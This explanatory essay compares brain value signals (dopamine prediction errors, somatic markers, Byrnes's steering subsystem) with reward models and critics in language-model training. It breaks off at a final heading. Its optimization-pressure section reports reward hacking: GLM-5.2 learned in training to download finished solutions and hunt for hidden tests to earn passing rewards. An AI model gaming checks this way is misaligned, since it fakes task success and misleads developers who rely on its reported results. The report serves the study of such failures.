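# Fast Learned Value Signals in Brains and What They Suggest for AI Reward Models

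## Reward, value and prediction error in brains and in AI training

In reinforcement learning, a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to good results and less likely to repeat actions that lead to bad ones. Psychologists began studying this process in animals at the end of the nineteenth century. Computer scientists turned these findings into algorithms in the 1980s, and AI developers now use descendants of those algorithms to train the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents.

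Brains and AI training both rely on quick estimates of how good a situation is. A person can feel uneasy about a deal before working out what is wrong with it. During training, a second network may grade a language model's answer with a single number. These estimates come from past experience, and researchers disagree about how well they work when circumstances no longer resemble that experience. Some think human emotions work in so many settings because they are simple. Others credit innate circuits that keep correcting what people learn to want. A third group expects any learned score to fail once a capable system optimizes against it, and a fourth doubts that the brain keeps a single measure of value. The dispute is hard to follow without understanding the difference between reward and value.

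### Reward, value and the error between them

Reward is the signal that counts as good or bad in itself for a learning system, such as a drop of juice for a thirsty monkey or a grade for a model's answer. Value is a forecast of reward, and a value function is a learned estimate of the total reward to expect from the present situation onward. When a monkey hears a tone that always precedes juice, its situation has a high value even before the juice arrives. In *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the OpenAI co-founder, Sutskever gives the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once, before the game ends, that something went wrong.

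Value functions have to come from somewhere, and the idea of how animals acquire them grew out of a puzzle about conditioning. Early theorists assumed that an animal links a cue to food whenever the two occur close together. Leon Kamin showed that this is false. He trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it, and the rats learned nothing about the second cue. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, treat this result, known as blocking, as the finding that made surprise the engine of learning. In the 1970s the Rescorla–Wagner model put it into mathematics: the more unexpected the outcome, the larger the change in what the animal expects. But that model dealt in whole trials and had no notion of time within them. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto supplied one in the 1980s with temporal difference learning,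 which corrects each value estimate toward the reward just received plus the next value estimate. Its central quantity is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the learner has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, r is the reward received in between, and V stands for the learner's current value estimates. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, made one step later and with more information. The learner moves its old estimate, V(s), part of the way toward the new one by adding αδ, where the learning rate α sets how far it moves.

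In a simple example, a monkey hears a tone, waits through a short delay and then gets one drop of juice, worth 1. To keep the arithmetic easy, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and every value starts at 0. The tone comes at random moments, so nothing predicts it, and the value of the time before it stays at 0. The prediction error is therefore V(tone) when the tone starts, V(delay) − V(tone) when the delay begins, and 1 − V(delay) when the juice arrives.

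| Trial | Error at tone | Error at start of delay | Error at juice | V(tone) after trial | V(delay) after trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the first trial the juice is entirely unexpected, and only the delay gains value from it. On the second trial the delay already has some value, so the step from tone to delay produces a positive error, and the tone gains value even though juice never follows it directly. By the tenth trial nearly all of the error occurs at the tone. The errors in each row add up to 1 (apart from rounding), the size of the juice reward. Learning therefore moves the error to the earliest event that predicts the juice, rather than eliminating it.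 If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1. Midbrain dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much this pattern, which is why many neuroscientists interpret dopamine as a reward prediction error, though with growing reservations.

In this example, the monkey learned the tone's value from its estimate of the delay's value, before that estimate was accurate. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping. It is fast, but it also passes errors along. If the monkey had overestimated the delay's value, it would have overestimated the tone's value too.

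### How a reward model turns preferences into a score

Unlike a juice reward, a piece of advice needs a grader. People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade either one on a scale, so developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, note which answer a person (or another AI system) preferred, and train a reward model to reproduce those preferences. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, the score.

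A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to preferences. If answers A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the answer people chose. This raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability assigned to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.27 if the chosen answer was already 1 point ahead and 0.88 if it was 2 points behind. If 73 of every 100 raters prefer one answer, the scores settle about one point apart.

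The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 3 means nothing without another answer's score to compare it with. The formula also requires consistency. If A scores one point above B and B scores one point above C, then A must score two points above C, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a rater prefers A to C. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if each pair draws attention to a different quality, and no set of scores can fit those preferences.

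The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained a language model on example answers, then trained a reward model on human preferences, and finally used the reward model's scores to train the language model further. The reward in the last stage was the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. The penalty keeps the language model's output close to the kind of text for which the scores are meaningful.

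### What a value head adds, and why many developers dropped it

The algorithm in that last stage was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A model may write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it receives a single reward, which makes it hard to tell which tokens helped and which hurt. PPO therefore trains a value head, also called a critic, to predict the final reward from the unfinished answer after each token. The value head is trained to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the reward the attempt eventually earned.

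Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in three steps and gets it wrong, for a reward of 0. The value head's forecast was 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.2 after the second. With γ at 1, the temporal difference rule gives errors of +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. PPO can strengthen the first step and weaken the second, although the attempt as a whole failed. The quantity that PPO uses for this is the advantage, a weighted sum of the present error and later ones:

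advantage at step t = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ controls how much training relies on the value head. At λ = 0, training uses only the immediate error at each step, as above. At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, leaving the final reward minus the forecast at each step (−0.5, −0.8 and −0.2), so training now penalizes the good first step too. Lowering λ makes the estimates steadier but more affected by the value head's mistakes.

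Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value head. The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each token of a passing attempt gets +0.75 and each token of a failing one gets −0.25, before GRPO rescales these values by the spread of the group's rewards. Good steps inside a failed attempt get no credit. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails.

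Leaving out the critic loses that detail but makes training much less demanding. A PPO critic is often a second network as large as the model in training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, estimates that omitting it saves close to half of a run's memory. Value estimates for long chains of reasoning had also proved unreliable. After DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model did well with GRPO in January 2025, the open-source community largely adopted the method.

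DeepSeek trained a companion model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to its base model. This avoided the critic, which took substantial resources and was hard to train. DeepSeek also left out the neural reward model, because it had found that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, according to its report as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). In reward hacking, the language model learns to raise the score without doing the task better. DeepSeek instead checked R1-Zero's answers with fixed rules for accuracy and format.

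### Training recipes in late 2026

Companies that keep their models closed publish little about their training algorithms, so the evidence here comes from developers who release theirs. These developers now use fixed checks for much of the reward wherever a task allows them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes training a 375-billion-parameter model. Separate copies practiced search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, a verifier scored each outcome, and the team then merged the copies into one model. Developers still use learned judgment where no check exists. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with the model's own assessments of its outputs against written criteria, and these self-assessments serve as a reward model.

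Critics are coming back into use. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic-based method used to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). When agents write and test software, attempts at the same task take very different amounts of time, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. A critic allows training on one attempt per task. In tests on a smaller model, the method solved 29.8% of the problems on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against 27.0% for an improved GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5.2's tasks also ran so long that Z.ai split individual attempts into pieces, which made a group average awkward to compute. *S3AC* (2026) tested a critic-based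 method on a 397-billion-parameter model.

The best evidence on which approach wins comes from *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The result depended on how many attempts went into each update. For agents working at a computer's command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computing, 91 GPU-hours against 342. At 2,048 attempts, GRPO reached the same level as PPO with 18–29% less computing. In the paper's simulated control tasks, longer tasks generally favored the critic. That fits the direction of the field, since agents' tasks keep getting longer and each attempt keeps needing more computing. But these results don't show that a value head is necessary.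 Sutskever likewise told Patel that training could achieve the same things without a value function, only more slowly.

### Why the reward model and the value head fail differently

A reward model and a value head can look identical from the outside, because each is a large network that reads text and outputs one number. They differ in what happens when that number is wrong, and the validity of most comparisons between brains and AI training depends on this difference.

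The reward model defines what counts as good in training. Suppose it gives half a point too much to answers that sound confident. Nothing later in the run corrects this error, because the run has no other measure of quality. The language model shifts toward confident answers, scores rise, and every measurement inside the training loop shows progress. A value head in the same run learns to predict the extra half point, and its prediction is accurate because the reward model does award it. Even a perfect value head therefore reproduces the reward model's error. People can correct the reward model by collecting new comparisons and retraining it, but only if they notice the error.

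The value head only predicts reward, so further reward can correct it. If it forecasts 0.8 for attempts that fail, minimizing the squared error against their rewards of zero lowers the forecast. *Li²SAO* (2026) shows this process in a real run that reproduced a critic-based method without the usual pretraining of its value head. This "cold" critic held back early learning, but once its forecasts tracked actual outcomes, it became useful for assigning credit across long sequences of tool use.

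Inaccurate forecasts can still damage the model before reward corrects them. Hou and colleagues traced much of the instability in their training to this problem, and responded by updating the value head twice for each update of the model. More data of the same kind does not always help. Wei and colleagues point out that larger batches average out noise but do not remove the bias that comes from bootstrapping on a poor critic.

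Whether a network is a value head or a reward model depends on its role in training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took a critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics problems, froze it, calibrated its output and continued training the language model with that output as the only reward. Before the freeze, the network was a value head, and training on each graded answer could correct its errors. Freezing it and using it as the reward made it a reward model, and its remaining errors became part of what the language model was trained to maximize.

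### Which brain signals match which

The brain's counterpart of reward would be whatever makes juice good for a thirsty animal that has never tasted it. The usual candidates are innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that respond to taste, pain and the state of the body. The value head's usual counterpart is a store of learned values in the connections from the cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Neuroscientists liken dopamine to δ, the error that updates the stored values, rather than to reward or value.

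Feelings are harder to classify because affect, meaning states that feel good or bad, seems to include both reward and value signals. The pain of touching a hot stove behaves like negative reward, since it doesn't have to be learned and experience doesn't remove it. Dread of the stove behaves like value because it comes from experience and can fade after enough harmless encounters with a cold stove. Sutskever was thinking of this second kind of signal when he compared emotions to a value function. It also includes Antonio Damasio's somatic markers, which are bodily feelings that experience has linked to an option. Anyone who draws conclusions about AI reward models from human feelings has to specify which kind they mean, since a learned feeling corresponds more closely to the value head.

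*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) applies the analogy in the other direction, using terms from neuroscience for units inside language models that carry value information. Its "value neurons" make up under 1% of a layer, and a simple probe can use them to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. Its "dopamine neurons" track jumps and drops in the chance of a correct answer from one paragraph of reasoning to the next. Switching off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random units left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call this result preliminary because some of the chosen units may be unusually active ones, and switching those off would do damage for reasons unrelated to value. Still, the result suggests that a model can contain something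 like a value function without anyone adding one as a separate part.

### What one number keeps and what it loses

A reader judging an essay notices its accuracy, tone and length, and perhaps a dangerous piece of advice. A reward model reduces all of this to a single number, such as 2.1. This fixes how far a pleasant tone can make up for inaccuracy in every later use of the score. Two essays that score 2.1 may be good for unrelated reasons, and nobody can recover those reasons from the score.

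Xu and colleagues argue that if the reward is a simple pass or fail, the probability of a pass is all that is needed to predict it, and the rest of the network's internal state is redundant for that prediction. A value head that reduces this state to a single number, such as 0.6, therefore loses nothing relevant as long as the goal is still to pass the same test. If the goal changes to producing a short or safe answer, that number doesn't help.

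Animals seem to learn more than value. Dudhabhate and Costa note that temporal difference learning reduces what an animal learns to a single quantity, yet experimenters since Edward Tolman have shown that animals exploring freely, without reward, learn associations between neutral events and use them later. Blocking experiments also hint at this, because changing the outcome's sensory properties, like changing its amount, can restore an animal's ability to learn about the second cue. If the error were computed purely from value, a new flavor would affect it only if the animal liked it more or less than the old one.

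### Three ways to leave the training distribution

Researchers call a situation off-distribution when it differs systematically from the situations a system learned from. The term covers changes that can make a value signal less reliable in quite different ways, and we can learn little about one kind of change from evidence about another.

The inputs may be the only thing that changes, as when the monkey hears an unfamiliar tone or a reward model trained on everyday questions has to score a legal brief. Juice is still good and a sound brief is still better than an unsound one, so the only question is whether the estimate extends correctly to the new case. A value head that is still in training will correct a wrong estimate as rewards come in, but a reward model will not.

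Needs or goals may change while the inputs stay familiar. A monkey that has just drunk its fill hears a familiar tone, which now leads to juice it does not want. A cached value, which is stored from past experience and used without working out consequences, stays high until new experience lowers it. An inferred value, which the animal works out when needed from its knowledge of what leads to what, can fall at once. The same thing happens in AI training when a developer decides that answers should be brief after raters have spent months rewarding thorough ones. The reward model's inputs are still familiar, but its scores are out of date.

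Optimization pressure arises because a system searches for whatever raises the score, and this search favors cases where the score is too high. This can happen even if the world and people's needs stay the same. If each score is true quality plus an independent error, both are normally distributed and equally variable, and the error averages zero across randomly picked answers, then an answer picked for scoring 4 points above average has, on average, only 2 points of extra quality and 2 points of error. Harder selection increases both, and if the largest errors exceed the largest differences in quality, further search adds almost nothing but error.

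Replacing the reward model with a fixed check does not remove this pressure. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 learned during training to download finished solutions from GitHub and search the file system for hidden tests, and that it attempted such tricks more often than its predecessor. Its reward was pass or fail, and the tricks earned a pass, so Zhipu AI had to add a filter and an AI judge to catch them. A value head in ordinary PPO is under less pressure, because training uses its forecasts mainly as a baseline. It comes under full pressure when a system searches directly for actions with a high forecast, or when developers freeze the value head and use it as the reward.

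## The view that emotions are a simple and robust value function

Ilya Sutskever suspects that emotions play much of the role of a value function in people, and that they keep working in unfamiliar circumstances because they are simple. He drew the idea partly from the case of a man whose brain damage had left him unable to feel emotions or make decisions. Sutskever did not name the man, but he resembles a patient whose case the neurologist Antonio Damasio used in the 1990s to argue that sound decisions depend on feelings. Damasio also proposed how a feeling could carry what someone has learned from past outcomes, which Sutskever's analogy does not explain.

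### The patient behind the theory

Researchers first called the patient EVR, and Damasio later called him Elliot. He had a family and a successful accounting career. At 35 he had surgery for a benign brain tumor that had grown to the size of a small orange, according to Time's *Glimpses of the Mind*. The surgery damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eyes.

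He scored at or above the normal level on tests of intelligence, memory, language and attention, and he talked knowledgeably about business and the economy. But Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, recount that he lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganized, went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, saw his marriage end, took up briefly with a disreputable partner and eventually had to move in with his parents. Small decisions could take him whole days. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, quote the original 1985 case report by Paul Eslinger and Damasio, in which he needed about two hours to get ready for work. To pick a restaurant, he would compare seating plans, menus and management, drive to each place to see how busy it was, and still not decide.

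In *Descartes' Error*, his 1994 book for general readers, Damasio recalls meeting "the coolest, least emotional, intelligent human being one might imagine." The man had the knowledge, memory and logic usually considered sufficient for rational behavior, but he no longer behaved rationally. The only other significant change was in his ability to experience feelings, and Damasio concluded that feeling must be part of the machinery of reason. He reports finding the same combination in many other patients over the next two decades.

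### From a bad outcome to a gut feeling

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes how this machinery might work. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance who never pays it back. When she realizes the money is gone, her stomach tightens and her heart speeds up. The parts of her brain that map the body register the change, and her ventromedial prefrontal cortex then stores only a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. The facts of the episode stay in other parts of the cortex, and the bodily state doesn't need to be stored because the body can produce it again.

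Years later, another charming person asks her to invest in a business. She remembers relevant facts, and at almost the same moment the link revives the old bodily state. Damasio describes two routes for this. In the "body loop," the prefrontal cortex activates deeper structures such as the amygdala and hypothalamus, the body tenses up, and the brain senses it. In the "as-if body loop," signals go straight to the brain's body maps, which take on the pattern they would have if the body had changed. Damasio believes the body loop evolved first and that the brain may now use the as-if loop more often.

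The revived state, called the somatic marker, coincides with the thought of investing and marks it as bad. The woman may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may bias her without her knowledge, for instance through dopamine. Either way, she can drop the option early and reason carefully about the few that remain. Without markers, Damasio argues, options and outcomes become "virtually equalized," and a person has to work through many combinations by logic alone. That would explain the hours EVR spent on restaurants. Damasio adds that random and impulsive choices are a related pattern.

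A somatic marker works much like a cached value. Damasio distinguished markers, which are learned from experience, from reactions that need no learning. He proposed that a sudden loud noise triggers a bodily response through a simpler network that bypasses the cortex, so damage to the prefrontal cortex should leave that response intact.

His group tested this prediction by measuring tiny changes in sweating. Patients with ventromedial damage reacted normally to loud noises, but not to pictures of disasters and mutilation. In a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task, they reacted normally to losing money but lacked the rising response that healthy players showed before a risky choice. In reinforcement learning terms, they still registered bad outcomes but no longer predicted some of them. However, Linquist and Bartol point out that the patients reacted normally to the pictures when they described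 them aloud, which suggests that the links still existed but the images alone failed to activate them.

### Sutskever's argument

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel about a man who had lost his emotional processing to a stroke or an accident and no longer felt sadness or anger. The man remained articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever wondered whether AI models could acquire what this man had lost by training on enough text. When Patel asked what the machine learning counterpart of emotions might be, Sutskever answered that it should be "some kind of a value function thing." He later said, more carefully, that emotions may modulate the human value function in some important way that evolution hard-coded.

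Patel said that emotions are impressively useful for something so simple. Sutskever replied that complexity trades off against robustness. Complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful across a very broad range of situations. People inherited most of their emotions from earlier mammals, with some fine-tuning and some social emotions added later. He thinks that because these emotions are simple, they still serve people well in a world very unlike the one they evolved in.

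Sutskever's other example was a teenager learning to drive. Nobody grades each turn of the wheel, but the teenager immediately senses how badly they are driving and can drive after about ten hours of practice. Sutskever attributed this to the teenager's value function and called the human value function "very, very robust," with a few exceptions related to addiction.

He qualified the argument by noting that hunger, if it counts as an emotion, guides people badly where food is abundant. He thinks a value function mainly speeds up learning, and he considers AI models' poor generalization a more fundamental problem than their lack of one. He also offered his account of emotions as only one interpretation of the evidence.

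The driving example may not be about emotions. Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever argued that people's ability to learn mathematics and programming suggests that they just have better machine learning, since both skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. Driving is also recent, although it relies on much older abilities such as vision. A new driver's sense of doing badly could be robust because people are good learners, however simple or complex their emotions are.

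### How the retold case compares with the clinical one

If Sutskever had EVR in mind, some details had changed by the time he told the story. EVR's brain damage came from a tumor and its removal, and he spent hours on shaving, restaurants and small purchases, not socks. Others had already retold the story loosely. After hearing Damasio lecture, Monbiot (1996) wrote in *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* that patients like EVR can spend hours deciding which of two doors to enter. Sutskever's description of a man who felt nothing and could hardly decide anything matters more to the argument than whether the example is socks or doors.

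Damage to this region does not eliminate emotion. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients tend to show less guilt, empathy and embarrassment but more anger, frustration and irritability. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Patients rejected unfair offers more often than healthy players did, which is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of feeling. Studies also conflict, with one finding sharp drops in negative emotion and a later one finding normal responses to moods induced in the laboratory and a more negative disposition overall.

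EVR could also still make decisions. According to the 1985 report, he answered moral dilemmas sensibly and "without hesitation," although a 1991 report describes him as reluctant to choose. Given everyday social problems, he came up with more solutions and foresaw more consequences than healthy people did. Outside the laboratory, he was sometimes rash, as in his business venture. A theory has to explain how one lesion could cause both endless deliberation and rash choices, which seem like opposite faults.

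Linquist and Bartol think researchers have misidentified which part of EVR's decision-making was impaired. They divide a decision into five stages: noticing that a decision is needed, generating options, thinking them through, evaluating them and acting. They think EVR's test results suggest that the middle stages were intact, and that he had trouble noticing when to decide or acting on his decisions. Eslinger and Damasio had themselves observed that he was "not spontaneously motivated for action," even to wash and eat in the morning. If Linquist and Bartol are right, we can learn little about value functions from his case, because he could still compare options.

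But this conclusion rests largely on one man's answers to hypothetical questions, with nothing to gain or lose. Later studies of groups of patients fit the value-function view better. Someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should choose X over Z. Schneider and Koenigs cite research in which patients with ventromedial damage did so less consistently than healthy people, but they also cite a study that found patients' choices consistent, so this result is unsettled.

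The same damage causes false memories and makes it harder to imagine the future. One commentator on Sutskever's interview asked whether the man's injury had disrupted his thinking as well as his feelings, and injuries to this region often disrupt both. We therefore can't use the case to isolate what emotion contributes to a decision.

Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, separates Damasio's theory into a general and a specific version. In the general version, bodily states implement preferences and nobody can decide without them. In the specific version, they help people anticipate the long-term results of their options. She concludes that the evidence doesn't adequately support either version. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) note that much of that evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task. Sutskever needs something like the general version, but Colombetti considers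 it so loosely stated that it is unclear what could refute it.

### The affect heuristic

Psychologists have found a similar shortcut in healthy people, which Paul Slovic and colleagues call the affect heuristic. When people judge how risky or useful something is, they consult how good or bad it makes them feel. This account does not depend on signals from the body.

The main evidence is that people tend to rate technologies they see as more beneficial as less risky. In reality, risk and benefit tend to go together, since few people would tolerate a dangerous technology that was also useless. But people who like nuclear power tend to rate it as both useful and safe, and those who dislike it tend to rate it as neither. In experiments published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues found that this pattern grew stronger when people had to answer quickly. They also told some participants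 only about a technology's benefits. Participants who came to see the technology as more beneficial tended to see it as less risky too, although they had learned nothing about its risks.

This fits part of Sutskever's picture, because a single good-or-bad feeling is fast and a person can apply it to almost anything, from pesticides to investments. But it can still be wrong about much of what it is applied to. Feelings are an especially poor guide to quantities. Slovic and colleagues found more support for airport safety equipment when they described it as saving 98% of 150 lives than when they described it as saving 150 lives, even though the first benefit is smaller. Their explanation was that 98% of anything sounds clearly good, while 150 lives is hard to judge on its own.

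### Does simplicity make a signal robust?

There are good statistical reasons to expect simple models to generalize well. A model with few parameters cannot fit the noise in its training data very closely, so it tends to do about as well on new cases as on old ones. But this assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the old. When the world changes, a simple rule keeps working only if the relationship it relies on still holds.

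The rule that sweeter food is better worked for ancestors who foraged, because ripe fruit was both sweet and nourishing. A more complicated rule that also relied on the color of the local berries might have failed in the next valley, where the simple rule still worked. But in a supermarket, the same simple rule favors candy, because sweetness no longer indicates nourishment. Hunger, Sutskever's own exception, fails for much the same reason despite being among the simplest signals people have, so simplicity isn't enough to make a value function robust.

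His argument works only if emotions are simple in the relevant way, guide people well in modern life, and do so because they are simple. Each of these claims is open to doubt.

An emotion can take a great deal of computation to produce, even if its output is only a feeling that something is good or bad. To feel ashamed, a person has to work out what other people know and think. Sutskever told Patel that he finds it mysterious how evolution made people care about their social standing. The body has sensors for smells but none for social standing, which the brain has to infer from many clues. Patel suggested that the brainstem supplies an old directive, such as to seek a successful mate, and the cortex works out what success means today. If he is right, emotions adapt to the modern world largely because of the cortex, the complicated part of the system. Commentators on the interview objected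 that even the output isn't simple, since people tell envy from jealousy and guilt from shame, and each of these emotions carries more information than a single number.

Sutskever relies on everyday observation to judge how well emotions work. Damasio was more cautious, and wrote in *Descartes' Error* that emotions and feelings "can cause havoc" in reasoning under certain circumstances. We also can't infer from the fact that most people cope how well their emotions would do alone. Friends, laws and slower reasoning help correct many of the mistakes that feelings lead to, and people have designed much of the modern world to suit the feelings they already have.

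EVR's case cannot show that simplicity makes emotions robust. At most, it shows that people need a certain part of the brain to live an ordinary life. A fragile part can be just as necessary as a robust one, and removing it does not show how it would have performed in unfamiliar conditions. EVR had trouble with office work, shopping and choosing restaurants, which were all familiar to him.

The case also concerns learned feelings, whereas Sutskever credits evolution. Somatic markers come from a person's own experience, and the patients kept innate reactions, such as those to loud noises. Schneider and Koenigs report that people who suffered the same damage in infancy or early childhood grow up with fairly normal intelligence but severely impaired social behavior. In one study, such patients endorsed worse moral violations than people injured as adults did, including self-serving violence.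 This suggests that the learned feelings matter a lot. If the early-injured patients also kept their innate reactions, those reactions were not enough to give them ordinary values.

Even if simplicity did make emotions robust, it would not do the same for today's reward models. Their output is simple, like that of emotions, but the network that computes it has billions of parameters and can easily fit accidents of its training data, such as raters' preference for longer answers. Sutskever's argument would favor something closer to a short fixed rule, such as a test that a program either passes or fails, but GLM-5.2 trained on rewards of that kind and learned to download finished solutions.

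## The view that innate circuits keep learned values on track

Sutskever found it mysterious that evolution could make people care about something as abstract as social standing. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the research organization Astera, has proposed in detail how it might have done so. In his model, most of the brain starts with almost no knowledge, and a smaller, largely innate part continually trains it in what to want throughout life. Learned feelings can be complicated, and even wrong at first, because the innate part keeps correcting them.

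### How the brain judges a thought

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine Asterisk, summarizes Byrnes's model, which divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, starts out much like an untrained neural network. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes fix most of its wiring. It produces reflexes and drives and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem.

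Suppose a woman sees a box of chocolates and thinks of eating one. Her cortex produced this thought, just as it produces memories and plans. Hundreds or even thousands of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, respond to the thought. Each forecasts one innate reaction. One predicts a sweet taste, others predict goosebumps, tears or flinching, and one estimates how good the thought is overall. Byrnes calls the set of forecasts a scorecard.

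The scorecard lets innate circuits respond to ideas that played no part in their evolution. The genome can't contain a rule about chocolates or job interviews, because people form those concepts during their lives and nothing determines in advance which neurons will represent them. The scorecard's sweet-taste entry means the same thing in every brain, so the genome can contain a rule about that entry. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about things like pain and hunger, and produces a signal that Byrnes calls valence. A thought with high valence persists and can start to control the muscles, while one with very low valence disappears and the cortex produces another. Someone might therefore think of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead, and end up at the café.

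The scorecard already includes a learned guess of the valence. The steering subsystem can accept this guess or override it, and Byrnes suspects that it often does something in between, such as taking a weighted average:

valence = w × learned guess + (1 − w) × innate verdict

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the steering subsystem relies on learning. Say the woman's guess for chocolate is +0.6 after years of enjoying it, but she is nauseous and her innate circuits give −0.8. If w is 1, the valence is +0.6 and she takes a chocolate. If w is 0.5, the valence falls to −0.1 and she probably doesn't. An override can also make something more attractive. Byrnes uses this to explain why salt-deprived animals suddenly approach a cue for a salty taste they had learned to avoid.

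The learned guess then moves toward the valence that the steering subsystem set. After an override, that valence carries new information, as a reward does. When w is 1, the predictor learns only from later guesses, which is bootstrapping. Byrnes therefore describes valence as a mixture of reward and value function.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

In another of Patel's interviews, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone, who once worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, explained how a reflex could come to respond to language. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus. If something small, dark and high-contrast moves quickly toward a person's body, innate circuits that have no concept of a spider make the person flinch. The flinch probably also counts as negative reward, but this teaches the person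 only to avoid that situation and the actions that led to it.

Meanwhile, neurons in a region such as the amygdala learn to predict the flinch slightly before it happens. This predictor receives input from the cortex, so it can use anything the person perceives or thinks about. Suppose a boy first flinches at a spider in the kitchen. The predictor forecast 0 and the flinch counts as 1, so the error is 1. If the learning rate is 0.5, his concepts of "spider" and "kitchen" each gain a weight of 0.5. Later he enters the kitchen, sees no spider and does not flinch. The forecast was 0.5, so the weight of "kitchen" drops to 0.25. Then a spider startles him in the garden, and the weight of "spider" rises to 0.75. When his sister later tells him there's a spider on his back, her words activate the same concept, so the predictor forecasts a flinch at 0.75 even though it was never trained on that sentence.

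Patel had asked how this could happen without any supervision for the spoken word. Marblestone answered that the reflex depends on a few simple sensors, while its predictor draws on everything the cortex has learned. He gave a similar account of social shame. He would be embarrassed if the AI researcher Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly, although neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when the human brain evolved. Innate circuits that detect simple signs of friendliness or status could have trained a predictor that now responds to the thought of LeCun's displeasure.

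The problem with this account is that the boy's fear of the word "spider" would soon vanish. Each time he heard it and nothing touched him, the forecast would be wrong, and the same learning rule would halve the weight. Byrnes's solution is that the steering subsystem can let a prediction trigger the reaction it predicts. The boy tenses up because the predictor fired, so the forecast comes true and the error is zero.

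Byrnes (2025), in *Reward Function Design*, imagines a person who gets negative reward only while a spider is visible. Closing their eyes would end the punishment, and they would learn that an unseen spider is nothing to worry about. But if the learned predictor feeds into the reward, merely believing that a spider is near is unpleasant, and further learning preserves the fear. Part of the reward is therefore learned in this model, whereas a textbook reward function is fixed.

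The same mechanism can preserve a mistake. Byrnes (2025) notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that a person with a spider phobia can encounter harmless garden spiders thousands of times and stay afraid, because each fearful reaction reinforces the fear. Changing it may require carefully designed exposure therapy.

### Where the robustness would come from

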